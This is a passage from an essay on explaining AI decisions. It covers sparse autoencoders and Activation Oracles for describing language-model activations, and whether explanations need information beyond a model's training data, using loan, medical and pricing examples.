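where b is a constant starting point, each d is a direction and each f is the amount of it present. "Sparse" means that nearly all the amounts are zero. Karvonen and colleagues trained autoencoders with 65,000 features, of which about 80 were active for a typical token. Researchers hope that each feature corresponds to something recognisable, such as sports stadiums, more often than single units do.

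The choice of text should matter for two reasons. First, an autoencoder learns the features that best reconstruct the activations it receives during training, and a feature for a concept that occurs in one token in a million barely reduces the average error. The autoencoder may use its limited list for more common concepts instead, so one trained on news articles could lack a feature for a rare disease even if the language model has learned about it. Second, people or other language models name each feature by looking at passages that activate it, so a poor choice of passages can produce a wrong name, as the wrong probe pictures can for image classifiers. Measuring these effects would require training autoencoders on different texts and comparing them on the same model. Karvonen and colleagues did not report such a comparison.

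The researchers used autoencoders to make more training data for their oracles. GPT-5 mini helped select about 45,000 features with good descriptions, and the researchers turned these into 180,000 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a feature was related to stadiums. In another exercise, the oracle had to produce the passages that activated a feature most. These additions gave modest gains on some yes-or-no tasks, but they hardly helped in the tests with hidden information and sometimes made results slightly worse. The researchers left them out of the final mixture. More varied training data therefore does not always improve an explainer.

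### When the textbook is already in the training data

The hypothesis is easiest to defend for a model trained on a few columns of records. A loan classifier has no data on lending law, and MYCIN had no information about teeth. But a large language model has learned from much of the world's written text, including medical guidelines and textbooks. If it advised against tetracycline for a child, it could also explain that the drug stains growing teeth. When an explanation needs only general knowledge like this, it may not require anything beyond what the model learned in training.

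The hypothesis can be defended for a language model with a narrow task by counting only the data the task requires. A model that only sorts loan applications, for example, doesn't need pharmacology. This defense fails for a general-purpose model, because its task is to produce all kinds of text, including explanations. The data it needs to answer medical questions well overlap almost completely with the data it needs to justify the answers. For general knowledge in such models, the hypothesis seems to be wrong, unless the question concerns something very recent or never written down.

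Case facts are different. Let T be all the text a language model learned from. If T contains nothing that bears on which explanation a particular applicant needs, beyond what the application and decision already reveal, then

H(E | X, Y, T) = H(E | X, Y).

In the earlier example, two of four identical applicants were waiting for an insurer to pay a hospital bill. A model trained on every book on insurance could still have 1 bit of uncertainty about which advice to give. Asking the applicant could help, but the reply would be new information, as the hypothesis predicts.

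In *Explainable AI Reloaded*, Ehsan and Riedl (2024) give the example of a salesman whose AI system recommends a price and lists the main factors behind it, such as costs and sales targets. The client finds the price too high and leaves. The salesman did not know that more than 65% of his colleagues had rejected the system's recommendations, or that a director had sold the product at a loss because of budget cuts during a pandemic. Ehsan and Riedl propose showing who did what with earlier recommendations, when, and why. They cite a study in sales, cybersecurity and healthcare in which such records helped people judge how much to trust an AI system.

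Aziz's missing facts would have improved the price as well as the explanation, so his example doesn't show that explaining takes more knowledge than deciding. The hospital bill example shows this only if the lender's policy is to refuse anyone whose current debt is too high. Under that policy, the refusal is correct regardless of the insurer's payment, but the advice depends on it. If the lender would have approved the loan on learning about the payment, the decision and the explanation lacked the same fact.

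A language model may also lack information about who is asking. Ehsan and Riedl ask how knowing what activates "neuron #2142" would help a high-school student who uses ChatGPT for homework. An engineer might want that information. The model's training text contains explanations for both audiences, so it only needs to identify its audience, which often takes a single question. Finding out what a particular person already understands can take longer, since an explanation that satisfies one doctor may leave another asking why.

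Textbooks describe how language models work in general, but text written before a model existed can't describe what that model's activations mean. The input and the model's weights determine every activation, so in principle no information about the computation is missing, but the training text doesn't show how to put those activations into words. LatentQA and Activation Oracles address this by pairing activations with descriptions, much as TED paired loan decisions with reasons. Karvonen and colleagues also cite an experiment in which models that had learned to explain computations explained their own better than a different model's.

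This supports the weaker form of the hypothesis, except that the extra data don't have to be more diverse than the original training data. A million examples is a small dataset for a language model, and training an oracle for the smaller Qwen model took only ten hours on one processor. Many of the examples use ordinary web pages and conversations, the kind of text such models already learn from. They help because they connect that text with activations, which the original training data didn't do.

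Sometimes even those connections are not enough. The oracle that had trouble reporting a preference for Italian food was trained in the usual way, starting from a model with that preference. An oracle that started from an ordinary model did better on the same activations. If a preference developed gradually during training, there might be no ordinary model to start from.
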